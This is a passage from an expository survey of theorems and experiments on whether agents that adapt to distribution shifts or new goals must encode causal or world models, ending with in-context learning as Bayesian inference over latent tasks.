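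Richens and Everitt tested the recovery method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, an arrow between them in a random direction, and a decision with two options. When the regret bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift, the method still found the correct graph about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each agent was a program rather than a trained network. It calculated the best decision from the true causal model and chose at random whenever both decisions satisfied the regret bound. The experiment shows that the method tolerates mistakes by the agent, but it is not evidence that trained agents acquire causal models.

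### Agents that affect their environment

Most real agents change their surroundings, which the first assumption rules out. Richens and Everitt expected that this assumption could be dropped from their proof, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved an extension that covers such agents. One of their examples is a factory robot that moves around, handles tools and transforms products.

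*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), a shorter version, describes a procedure that also works backwards from the utility with flip points. In this version, the observer needs more information at the start, including which variables the decision directly affects and what else directly causes them. The procedure requires an optimal agent and does not recover the mechanisms of the variables that the decision directly affects. For example, if a self-driving car's choices directly affect which lanes are occupied, the observer could learn how lane occupancy affects traffic, but not how the car's choices affect lane occupancy.

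The extension also covers several agents that share an environment. The observer treats the other agents' policies as ordinary mechanisms, recovers the causal model from one robust agent, and can then calculate the best policies for the others. As in the original theorem, the shifts are announced and the agent must adapt without practice.

### New goals in an unchanged environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result in which the environment never changes and only the agent's goal does. The agent sees the full state of its environment, remembers everything that has happened, and receives a goal made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals in sequence. If its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible for every such goal, its policy determines the probability $P$ of moving from one state to another after a given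 action, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If a transition has a probability of 20% and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most about 8 percentage points when $n=51$ and 3 points when $n=501$.

This proof also relies on finding the point at which the agent's choice switches. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up an object on 20% of attempts. The observer has the robot choose between two goals, succeeding at most $r$ times in 50 attempts or succeeding more than $r$ times. An optimal robot switches from the second goal to the first when $r$ reaches about 10, which reveals the 20% success rate.

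The result does not apply to agents whose goals concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, because it only has to pick the best action.

They also tested the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents. Even so, the average error of the recovered probabilities was low and fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

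*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) explains why average performance can be enough. Suppose an agent must choose between an option that succeeds 75% of the time and one that succeeds 25% of the time. For each percentage point of probability it gives the worse option, its success rate falls by two-thirds of a percent of the best possible rate. An agent that falls 2% short of that best rate can therefore pick the worse option only 3% of the time. Nayebi combines many such choices to prove a version of the theorem for agents that act partly at random and have low regret only on average.

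The causal knowledge in these results is limited to how actions change the next state. Neither proof recovers an arrow between two variables in the same state. If $X$ and $Y$ in the table were two such variables, both graphs could give the same transition probabilities, and an agent could pursue any goal without knowing which variable caused the other. If the agent were then told that $X$ was fixed at 1, the best decision could depend on which graph was correct. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

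Nayebi also proved that even perfect performance on these goals does not generally reveal counterfactuals, such as whether a robot that dropped an object would have held on to it with a different grip.

### How demanding the premises are

The set of shifts in Richens and Everitt's theorem is very large. With ten yes-or-no variables, the four local interventions on each make more than a million combinations before any mixing. Mixtures of interventions that fix every variable can produce any distribution over the environment.

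The kind of shift matters more than the number of shifts. An agent that only had to handle announced changes to $Y$ would need to know that $Y$ normally equals 1 in 20% of cases, but could be optimal without knowing whether $X$ affects $Y$. If every announcement fixed all the variables, the agent wouldn't need any causal knowledge, because the announcement would describe the situation completely. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would reveal part of the causal model, but they do not prove which part. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a sepsis predictor needs a full causal graph if it only has to cope with outbreaks. Deployed agents are also rarely told what has changed, although Richens and Everitt reply that adapting without being told can only be harder.

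The words "almost all" exclude tasks whose probabilities and utilities balance exactly. If these numbers were drawn at random from a smooth distribution, such a task would have probability zero. But people sometimes design exact balances. In a fair game of chance, for example, a larger stake increases the spread of the winnings without changing their average, so an agent that cares only about the average would never need to know that the stake affects the winnings. Near balances are more common than exact ones. If a link has almost no effect on the expected utility, an optimal agent must still take it into account, but an agent with a little regret can ignore it.

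Low regret under every shift may be the hardest requirement to meet. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) examines the corresponding requirement for goals. If an agent isn't competent across the goals reachable in its real environment, one can construct a false model in which the same policy looks competent. An observer who overestimated the agent could then recover a model that explains its behaviour but misrepresents the environment.

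Current training may not produce models that meet the requirement. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) found that world models, which learn to predict how an environment develops, fail to recover the process behind the data or its true dynamics when trained with current objectives. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what a robust agent would need without implying that anyone has built one.

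Some shifts, such as a hospital's new admission rule, are selection effects, not interventions. The theorem assumes that the agent can handle at least the interventions in its set, not that every shift is an intervention. An agent that also copes with selection effects must therefore still have the causal model. But the theorem doesn't cover an agent that faces only selection effects, and Theorem 3 doesn't guarantee that a causal model would be enough for that agent.

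### Does the agent contain the model?

The idea that good control requires a model goes back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, such as a thermostat. The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out that the proof covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Richens and Everitt add that the "model" is just a fixed rule that assigns an action to each state of the system. The rule could assign the same action to every state, and it would then contain no information about the system. The 2025 paper proves that every good regulator has a model in a different sense of the word, but that model can also be trivial.

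Richens and Everitt describe their theorem as a more precise, causal version of this result. It avoids the trivial case by requiring success under shifts that change the best decision, so a constant policy would fail. The recovered model also has to match the real environment, whereas classic results in decision theory show only that a consistent agent behaves as if it had beliefs and preferences, not that its beliefs are true.

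Critics object that the theorem is about behaviour, so it can't show that the agent stores a graph or consults one when it decides. The recovered graph also depends on which variables the observer chooses. An observer who asked about diseases and symptoms would recover one graph, and one who asked the same agent about blood chemistry might recover another, if the agent was robust to interventions on both sets of variables. It would be odd to conclude that the agent contained both graphs as separate parts.

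Richens and Everitt's claim that the policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model answers part of this objection. If an agent is robust enough, the causal information must be somewhere in the system, and it must have come from the training data or built-in assumptions. But the claim doesn't establish what form the information takes or whether the agent can use it for anything else. Theorem 3 allows someone who has extracted the model to find the best policy for a new utility, but the agent itself might not be able to. Richens and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their work on goals, where they prove that the policy encodes a world model but not that the agent plans with it.

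The number of shifts does make a literal lookup table implausible. For ten yes-or-no variables, a table would need more than a million rows for the unmixed interventions alone, while a causal model in which no variable has more than two direct causes needs at most 40 probabilities. Limited network capacity therefore favors a compact representation, and separate mechanisms are an obvious candidate. This argument is not part of the proof, and it is much weaker when an agent only has to handle a few shifts.

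An agent can also know more than its behaviour shows. Richens and colleagues note that an agent might have learned an accurate model but plan badly with it. Its decisions would then violate the regret bound, and their method might recover little of the model, but probing the agent's internal activations could still reveal it.

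## Whether the theorem covers unannounced shifts

Richens and Everitt proved their theorem for announced shifts, but a model that adapts in context usually has only cases or observations from the new environment. They argue that the theorem also covers such models, because adapting to an unannounced shift is strictly harder than adapting to an announced one. This argument fails for a model given enough labelled cases from the new environment, because those cases can provide information that would otherwise have to come from a causal model.

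### The argument, step by step

Let $\sigma$ be the description of a shift and $\delta$ the theorem's limit on regret. Richens and Everitt make their case for unannounced shifts in a footnote, which comes down to four steps:

1. An agent that receives a description can ignore it, so it can do anything that it could have done without one.
2. Suppose that an agent has a regret of at most $\delta$ after every shift without a description. If we add $\sigma$ to its inputs and it discards $\sigma$, its decisions and its regret stay the same, so the theorem applies to it.
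3. Suppose instead that the agent forms its own estimate $\sigma'$ of the shift and acts on that. If its regret is still at most $\delta$ after every shift, the theorem applies to it too.
4. Any knowledge that announced shifts require is therefore also necessary for unannounced shifts.

Step 1 is true, but step 2 may not describe any possible agent. One example is the agent that sees nothing before deciding and scores a point if its decision matches $Y$. One shift forces $Y$ to 1 and another forces it to 0. If the agent can't tell which has happened, it can do no better in the worst case than toss a coin, which gives it a regret of 0.5 under both shifts. Letting the agent see a symptom doesn't help, because the shifts can fix the symptom as well. If both shifts give every patient the symptom, seeing one patient doesn't tell the agent whether everyone is sick or nobody is.

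Something similar happens in every task that the theorem covers. Richens and Everitt assume that no single policy is best in every environment. When the variables have finitely many values, this means that every fixed policy has at least a certain positive regret in some environment. If $\delta$ is below that amount, no agent can ignore the shift and still meet the bound, so step 2 is vacuously true. If $\delta$ is larger, some fixed policy may meet the bound, but an observer might learn nothing from it. In the example, a coin toss meets a bound of 0.5 and contains no information about $Y$.

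Step 3 has the same problem if the agent estimates the shift only from the inputs to its current decision, since its policy is then still a fixed rule. To do better, it needs other data from the new environment. But an agent with such data has it in place of a description of the shift, so its task is no longer strictly harder than the one in the theorem. Richens and Everitt's agent has no such data. They restrict the theorem to adaptation "without re-training".

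Ceriscioli and Mohan designed a planner that estimates the shift from its observations. It contains a causal model only because they supplied one.

### A learner that only counts

A very simple learner shows how much a context can replace. The analysis below is based on the theorem's premises, but Richens and Everitt do not state its result.

The learner starts with no knowledge of diseases. After a shift, it reads the records of diagnosed patients who have the symptom, calculates the share who were sick, and uses that share as its estimate for the next such patient. In the hospital where half of all patients now have the symptom, the right answer is 0.80, 0.31 or 0.16, depending on what changed and which way the causal arrow points. With 50 symptomatic patients, the standard error $\sqrt{p(1-p)/50}$ is about 0.06, small enough for the learner to tell 0.80 from the other two almost every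 time, and 0.31 from 0.16 about nine times in ten.

If the learner scores a point for each correct diagnosis, it only has to know whether most patients with the symptom are sick. Following the majority of $n$ past cases gives an expected regret of at most about $0.17/\sqrt n$ per symptomatic patient, whatever the true chance of sickness. That comes to 0.024 after 50 cases and 0.01 after about 300. The same method works for patients without the symptom. It doesn't need a list of possible shifts, and it works equally well under a new admission rule, which is not an intervention, as long as the new environment then stays fixed.

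The learner's program is the same whether the disease causes the symptom or the reverse, so the weights of a network that implemented it would contain no information about the direction of causation.

Even so, the observer in the theorem could recover a causal graph from a learner like this. In the earlier example, an agent tries to match $Y$, which equals 1 in 30% of cases with $X$ fixed at 1 and in 10% with $X$ fixed at 0. A regret bound of 0.1 was tight enough to reveal that $X$ affects $Y$. A learner that observes three cases and predicts the majority value meets that bound, because its expected regret is never above 0.09.

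The observer can test this learner with the same mixtures of interventions as before, letting it watch three cases before each vote. Over many repetitions, its votes split evenly at an optimal agent's flip points, which differ between $X$ fixed at 1 and $X$ fixed at 0 only if $X$ causes $Y$. The observer therefore gets the right graph, but the information about the graph comes from the cases the learner watched. If the observer had only described the shifts, as in the theorem, the learner would have had no cases to count.

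### Where the causal information is

Richens and Everitt come close to this conclusion in their remarks on transfer learning. They consider an algorithm that produces a policy from training data $\mathcal D_S$ and whatever data $\mathcal D_\sigma$ are available from the shifted environment. If the policy has low regret for every shift in the set $\Sigma$, their theorem implies that the causal model is identifiable from

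$$\mathcal D_S\cup\{\mathcal D_\sigma\}_{\sigma\in\Sigma},$$

which is the training data together with the data from every shifted environment. When an agent receives only descriptions, every $\mathcal D_\sigma$ is empty, so the graph has to come from the training data and built-in assumptions. For the counting learner, $\mathcal D_S$ is empty and the graph comes entirely from the contexts.

No single context needs to contain the graph. A learner that has read 50 records at one hospital has learned one fraction. Reconstructing the graph would require contexts from many environments and knowledge of which intervention produced each. So the theorem applies to the learner's decisions across all environments, but that doesn't imply that the learner knew the graph before the shift or knows it after adapting to one.

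Unlabelled context is an intermediate case. The undiagnosed patients in the example are equally consistent with a disease risk of 0.80 and a risk of 0.16 among those with the symptom. Calling these patients healthy loses 0.60 points per patient if the risk is 0.80, and calling them sick loses 0.68 if it is 0.16. The best hedge loses 0.32 at either risk, however many undiagnosed patients the model sees. To do better, a model has to treat some shifts as more likely than others.

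| What the agent receives after the shift | Can its regret be low after every shift? | What could make that possible |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the shift | Yes | A causal model |
| Only the case to be decided | No | |
| Unlabelled cases | No, only after some shifts | The cases, plus assumptions about what can change |
| Labelled cases | Yes, after enough of them | The cases alone |

### Low regret at once and low regret later

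The number of labelled cases needed depends on the number of inputs. With one symptom, 50 cases are enough. Ten yes-or-no symptoms can form 1,024 patterns, so a learner that counts each pattern separately would need more than 50,000 patients to see 50 of each, and would make many avoidable mistakes before then. If the regret bound had to hold from the first patient after the shift, no learner could meet it for every shift.

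A model that adapts well within a few cases must therefore already have some relevant knowledge. Twenty diagnosed patients with ten symptoms each supply at most 220 yes-or-no facts, while specifying an arbitrary rule for diagnosing all 1,024 symptom patterns takes 1,024 of them. If a model is reliably right after 20 patients, its weights must already exclude most of the possible rules. The weights might contain a causal model, but they could instead contain a list of the hospitals in the training data, or an assumption that each symptom adds a fixed amount to the risk.

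Counting can also work when changes keep coming. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) studies a gambler repeatedly choosing among slot machines whose average payouts change at unknown times. The context records only past choices and their payouts, so it never shows what the unchosen machines would have paid. One of the paper's two rules gives old payouts less weight, and the other counts only payouts within a recent window. Both favour machines that have paid well or that the gambler has rarely tried lately.

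Garivier and Moulines proved a lower bound on the total regret of any rule when payouts change abruptly, and showed that both counting rules come within a logarithmic factor of it. Neither rule uses a causal model. But the bound describes the worst case, and a gambler who knew that one fault affects several machines at once could still adapt faster.

### What an agent has to remember

An agent that must discover a shift from its own experience has to keep what it learns in memory. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about what that memory must distinguish. At the start of each episode, the agent enters an environment $\sigma$ that stays fixed but hidden. The agent sees its current state and its goal, and its memory $M_t$ can be any function of its past states and actions. It chooses actions using only this memory and the goal. Unlike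 the agents in the original theorem, it can affect its surroundings.

The theorem applies to pairs of environments with a shared bottleneck, which is a state where the agent has to act differently in each. Every policy that is close enough to optimal must reach this state, at a certain time $t$, with a probability of at least $\rho$. In each environment, the good actions at the bottleneck must beat all others by at least $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ in expected score, and no action can be good in both environments. Suppose an agent's expected score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in every environment and for every goal. Then

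$$\mathrm{TV}\ \ge\ 1-\eta_{\sigma}-\eta_{\tilde\sigma},\qquad \eta_\sigma=\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_\sigma}\,\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}.$$

TV is the total variation distance between the agent's memory distributions at the bottleneck in the two environments. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards.

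In the proof, an agent loses at least $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ when it acts wrongly at the bottleneck, so an agent that loses no more than $\varepsilon$ overall can act wrongly there at most a fraction $\eta$ of the time. It must therefore usually act differently in the two environments. Since the state and the goal are the same in both, the difference in action must come from a difference in memory.

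Suppose an agent reaches a fork after three steps with probability at least 0.9, a wrong turn lowers its score by 0.5 points, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the agent is within 0.05 points of the best score, each $\eta$ is about 0.11 and the distance is at least 0.77. If the two environments were equally common, someone who saw only the agent's memory at the fork could then identify the environment correctly at least 88% of the time.

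Nayebi proved a similar result that needs low regret only on average. The agent bets on whether an event will follow a certain sequence of actions. Suppose the event has at least a 75% chance after one history and at most a 25% chance after another, but the agent's memory is the same after both. The agent must then often bet wrongly after at least one of them. If a share $s$ of the tests involve such a pair, the average regret is at least $s/3$, so an agent with an average regret of 1% can confuse such histories in at most 3% of tests. Nayebi applies this to hidden regimes and concludes that the agent's memory must differ between regimes wherever a change of regime would reverse a confident bet.

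Knowing an agent's best bets may still tell an observer little about the environment. Nayebi constructed two environments in which the best bets are always the same but the probabilities differ, just as betting on an event is the better choice whether its chance is 60% or 90%. To recover the probabilities, the observer also has to offer the agent lotteries with known odds and see which ones it prefers to betting on the event. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that never chooses wrongly, the root-mean-square error of the estimated probabilities is at most 0.05.

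Yamin and colleagues' theorem thus shows that an agent has to recognise its environment only as far as the right action depends on it. It doesn't imply that the agent knows which mechanism changed or has a causal graph. Even the counting learner meets the theorem's requirement, because a record of 40 sick patients out of 50 differs from a record of 8 out of 50.

Yamin and colleagues need two further conditions to show that a memory contains a model of how actions affect the current state. First, some probe goals must depend only on the next state, such as one that awards a point for landing on a particular square. Second, the memory must contain enough information to predict the best achievable score on every probe goal after every action, to within $\varepsilon_{\text{val}}$. A decoder can then reconstruct the effects of each action from the memory with an error of at most $2(\varepsilon_{\text{val}}+\varepsilon_{\text{span}})$,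 where $\varepsilon_{\text{span}}$ measures how imperfectly the probe goals cover the details of interest.

The result follows mostly from these conditions. If an action has a 70% chance of reaching the square, the expected score on that probe goal is 0.7, so a memory that predicts the score already contains the probability. Low regret on ordinary goals doesn't guarantee such a memory. The decoder also gives only the effects of the agent's actions from its present state, which is less than a causal graph over all the variables.

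### ForkWorld

Yamin and colleagues tested their predictions in ForkWorld, a small grid shaped like a T. An agent walks along a corridor to a fork and must then reach the end of the upper or lower arm, depending on its goal. In half of all episodes, the actions "up" and "down" have swapped effects. The agent isn't told about the swap and sees no evidence of it in the corridor, so it has to try a vertical move and see where it ends up. Reaching the correct end earns one point, each move subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves.

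The six agents are deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. One has no memory. The stacked DQN receives the last three states and the two actions between them. Two recurrent versions (DRQNs) carry an internal state from step to step, and one also receives its previous action. The last two agents, called oracles, receive a label for the environment, so the shift is announced to them. Yamin and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 episodes with each of eight random seeds.

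They then trained a probe to tell from an agent's activations at the fork whether the actions were swapped, and a decoder to predict the next square from the activations and the chosen action. The last column of the table gives the error rate of always guessing the most common next square at the fork.

| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy after the first visit | Decoder error | Error from guessing |
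|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Stacked DQN | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| DRQN, states only | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| DRQN, states and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Oracle DQN | 1.00 | | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Oracle DRQN | 0.78 | | 0.00 | 0.52 |

The agent without memory succeeded 19% of the time, less than the 50% it could have achieved by always choosing the same arm. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to conflicting training signals, which often left the agent hovering at the fork or retreating into the corridor. The theorem explains why this agent can't do well in both environments, but not why it falls so far below 50%. The gap between its success rate and the others therefore partly reflects a training problem.

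The differences between the three agents with memory are too small to rank them. Movement in ForkWorld is deterministic, so a trained agent either always or never succeeds at a given combination of goal and environment. With four combinations and eight seeds, success rates of 0.75 and 0.88 correspond to 24 and 28 successes out of 32. The recurrent oracle scored only 0.78 even though it could see the label, which suggests that the recurrent agents were limited more by their training than by a lack of information.

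On an agent's first visit to the fork, the probe's accuracy was 0.48 for all four agents without a label, about as good as guessing. Even an ideal agent without a label must guess at first. A wrong first move lowers its score by about 0.04 points, because it adds two moves and delays the reward, so the ideal agent loses nearly 0.02 points on average. The theorem guarantees different memories only if the loss is below $\tfrac12\rho\gamma^T\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$, where $T$ is the latest time allowed for reaching the bottleneck. In ForkWorld this threshold is no more than the ideal agent's loss, so no agent without a label can meet the theorem's condition. The later visits support a looser conclusion, that successful agents remember the environment once they have seen evidence of it.

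The decoder results support the second theorem less directly, because Yamin and colleagues did not train the agents on probe goals or check that the agents' memories could predict the scores. The states-only DRQN's memory cut the decoder's error by 63%, while the stacked DQN's memory cut it by about 30%, even though the stacked DQN succeeded at least as often.

ForkWorld has only two environments, and the agents trained in both. An agent could succeed by recognising which environment it was in and recalling what to do. Testing whether it represented the effects of "up" and "down" separately would require changing only one of those effects.

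### Does causal structure make adaptation faster?

Causal structure could help an agent adapt faster even where it isn't necessary. The main experiments on this question update a model's weights, so they don't test in-context adaptation. They are still relevant because a model with fixed weights may also need fewer examples if fewer quantities have changed.

*A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) compared two models of a cause $A$ and an effect $B$, each with ten possible values. The causal model stored $P(A)$ and $P(B\mid A)$, and the anticausal model stored $P(B)$ and $P(A\mid B)$. Both can represent the same distributions, so they did equally well in the training environment. Bengio and colleagues then changed $P(A)$ without announcing it and let both models learn from new pairs of values. Over 10,000 runs, the causal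 model typically adapted faster. Its lead was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples, and both models eventually reached the same accuracy.

Bengio and colleagues explain that a mechanism the model has learned correctly, and that hasn't changed, is already at its best setting. Its expected gradient is therefore zero, so training on new examples doesn't systematically move it. If each variable has $N$ possible values, the causal model has to re-estimate only the $N-1$ free parameters of $P(A)$, while the anticausal model has to re-estimate all $N^2-1$. For $N=10$, that is 9 parameters compared with 99. They add that the advantage would be smaller if $P(B\mid A)$ had changed instead.

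Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, point out that this explanation is incomplete, because standard guarantees for gradient descent don't usually depend on the number of parameters to update. They depend on how far the parameters have to move. After $T$ examples, the expected error of the averaged parameters is at most

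$$\frac{c^{-1}\lVert\theta^{(0)}-\theta^*\rVert^2+cB^2}{2\sqrt T},$$

where $\theta^{(0)}$ and $\theta^*$ are the parameters before the shift and the best parameters after it, $c$ sets the step size and $B$ limits the size of the gradients. Only the distance $\lVert\theta^{(0)}-\theta^*\rVert$ differs much between the causal and anticausal models.

If the shift changes the cause, Le Priol and colleagues proved that the squared distance is at least $K$ times larger for the anticausal model, where $K$ is the number of possible values. An outbreak of sepsis is a shift of this kind. But suppose a faulty thermometer starts to give readings that have nothing to do with the patient. This changes the effect and makes it independent of the cause, so both models have to revise their conditional probabilities. The difference between the squared distances is then

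$$\delta_{\text{causal}}-\delta_{\text{anticausal}}=(K-1)\left(\lVert s_Y^*-m\rVert^2-R^2\right),$$

where $s_Y^*$ represents the new distribution of readings, and the point $m$ and radius $R$ depend on the old distribution. The causal model is closer to its goal only if the new readings fall within this radius. Otherwise the anticausal model has less far to go, even though it has more parameters to change.

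Their experiments used variables with 20 values and 100 randomly generated shifts of each type. When they drew the original probabilities evenly from all possibilities, the causal model adapted faster to changes in the cause and the anticausal model adapted faster to changes in the effect, but the causal model was faster on a balanced average of the two. When they drew probabilities concentrated on a few values, the causal model had only a slight advantage after changes in the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after changes in the effect. Similarly, for normally distributed variables, the causal model had a small advantage in one case and there was no difference in the other.

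In *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) tested larger systems of 10 or 20 variables. They trained a small network to predict each variable from the others. Some models could use all the other variables, while structured models could use only a variable's causes, only its effects, or both. For each test shift, the researchers replaced one variable's mechanism with random values, then trained the models further on complete examples from the changed system.

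The structured models adapted considerably faster than the models that used all the variables, which overfitted badly when they had only a few new examples. Most of the speedup came from information about which variables were directly connected. Models that used only the causes were slightly faster than the other structured models, so information about causal direction helped a little more.

Before any further training, models that used both causes and effects had the best average accuracy, because an effect is often good evidence about its cause. But after an intervention on the effect, they sometimes failed badly at predicting its causes, while models that used only causes remained reliable. Information about causal direction therefore helps more when a model must predict accurately immediately after such a change than when it can wait for new examples.

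## In-context learning as inference over latent tasks

The causal and anticausal models in those experiments adapted by changing their weights. A model with fixed weights has to adapt using its context, and the best-known account describes this as Bayesian inference. On this account, the model learns a range of possible tasks during training, and the context provides evidence about which one applies.

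### Hidden concepts in the training text

The account goes back to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), who asked in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* why a language model trained only to predict the next word of ordinary documents can learn from a list of solved examples. They argue that the sentences in a document usually share a hidden property, which they call a concept. Biographies in an encyclopedia, for instance, tend to go from name to nationality to occupation, so a model predicts them better if it recognises that it is reading a biography. The same skill helps with the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", which a model that infers the concept will complete with "Polish".

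The concept is an example of a latent task, the hidden variable that the examples in one context share. If $C$ is the context, $x$ the new input and $y$ the answer, the model's prediction is

$$p(y\mid x,C)=\sum_{\text{task}}p(y\mid x,\text{task})\,p(\text{task}\mid C).$$

The model makes a prediction under each task and weights that prediction by the probability of the task given the context. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to how common the task was in training multiplied by how likely it was to produce the context. A network that perfectly predicted text from a mixture of tasks would make the same predictions as this formula, even if nobody had trained it to learn from examples.

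Prompts are not natural documents, however. Real biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues therefore had to prove that the right concept wins in spite of these jumps. They represent each concept as a hidden Markov model, which generates text while moving at random between hidden states. Let $\theta^*$ be the right concept and $\theta$ a wrong one. Each example provides evidence for $\theta^*$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much worse $\theta$ predicts the example's tokens than $\theta^*$ does on average. The jumps between examples can provide misleading evidence, but only up to a fixed amount. The theorem requires that, for every wrong concept,

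$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)\;>\;\varepsilon^{\theta}_{\text{start}}+\varepsilon^{\theta}_{\text{delim}},$$

where $k$ is the number of tokens in an example and the two terms on the right limit the misleading evidence. The weight of each wrong concept then shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, and the model's preferred answer converges to the best one. Longer examples help because they add to the left side only.

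The theorem assumes that the prompt's concept occurred in training, that the model fits its training distribution exactly, and that the context is fully labelled. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many examples. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, a 2026 philosophy paper, correctly points out that the theorem does not cover arbitrary natural-language prompts.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues created a small artificial dataset called GINC. Its 1,000 training documents, about 10 million tokens in total, came from five concepts. Transformers trained on these documents became more accurate as prompts contained more examples, up to 64, and as each example became longer. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and the smallest vocabulary, a 4-layer transformer was right 60% of the time, a 12-layer one 81%, and a 16-layer one 85%. The 12-layer and 16-layer transformers predicted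 held-out text from the training distribution equally well, so skill at ordinary prediction doesn't fully determine how well a model learns from context. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time, reached 96%.

Three further experiments changed the data. Additional examples in the prompt didn't help when all the training documents came from a single concept. They also didn't help when the training documents contained random sequences of tokens, so variety alone is not enough. In the third experiment, Xie and colleagues trained a transformer on the usual five concepts and tested it on five new ones, which it failed to learn from context. This network therefore couldn't adapt to an unfamiliar environment, even though the networks could recognise a familiar one from labelled examples.

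### A true value outside the prior

As the earlier example with a true chance of 0.55 showed, a Bayesian that chooses from a short list can't learn a value that isn't on it. In some cases it doesn't even settle on a wrong value. Suppose a model has trained on two equally common kinds of hospital. Among patients with a certain symptom ($X=1$), 80% are sick in one kind and 20% in the other. At a new hospital, the context lists patients with the symptom and their diagnoses. A sick patient is four times as likely at the first kind of hospital, so three sick patients in a row make the odds $4^3=64$ to 1 in its favour. The model's prediction for the next patient is then

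$$0.8\times\tfrac{64}{65}+0.2\times\tfrac{1}{65}\approx 0.79.$$

Suppose the true rate at the new hospital is 50%, which the model's prior excludes. Each sick patient multiplies the odds by four and each healthy patient divides them by four, so the odds depend only on the difference between the number of sick and healthy patients. This difference drifts randomly and tends to grow in size. After 100 patients, an exact Bayesian has only an 8% chance of predicting 0.5, because that requires exactly 50 sick patients. Otherwise its prediction is above 0.76 or below 0.24. With more patients it usually becomes more confident, but its prediction keeps swinging between values near 0.8 and 0.2 and never settles on 0.5.

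A Bayesian predictor with a broader prior doesn't have this problem. If its prior makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, it predicts $(s+1)/(n+2)$ after seeing $s$ sick patients out of $n$, which is close to the observed fraction, $s/n$.

| Patients with the symptom | Prediction if the rate must be 20% or 80% | Prediction if any rate is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 sick | 0.68 | 0.67 |
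| 3 of 3 sick | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 10 of 10 sick | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 48 of 100 sick | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 52 of 100 sick | 0.80 | 0.52 |

Both columns use the same formula with different priors. After three sick patients, the two models are nearly impossible to tell apart. To find out which prior a network has learned, an experimenter therefore has to test it on tasks that the narrower prior excludes.

### Stored tasks and general rules

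Early experiments of this kind used linear regression. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer on linear functions of 20 inputs, with new random coefficients in each prompt. After 40 labelled examples of an unseen function, its normalised squared error was 0.0006, compared with about 1 for always predicting zero. Training had included 32 million sets of coefficients, but picking the best match among them would have given an error of about 0.2, so the transformer must have learned something more general than a list of tasks.

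Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, investigated how many training tasks this takes. They used functions of eight inputs, prompts with up to 16 labelled examples, and a fixed set of $M$ training tasks with coefficients $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$. They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The first knows only the training tasks and applies the mixture formula to them, which gives the estimate

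$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}e^{-E_l/2\sigma^2}}\;w^{(i)},\qquad E_i=\sum_j\left(y_j-w^{(i)\top}x_j\right)^2.$$

Here $E_i$ measures how badly task $i$ fits the examples, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise. The second predictor is ridge regression, which is ideal if the coefficients are drawn from a normal distribution.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training data for the same tasks made the transformer more like the first predictor below this threshold and more like ridge regression above it, where it solved new tasks almost as well as possible.

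They describe this behaviour as non-Bayesian because the transformer did worse on its training tasks than an exact Bayesian who knew those tasks would have. But ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a broader prior. The experiment shows that a network's effective prior can be broader than its training data, which a model needs to handle new environments.

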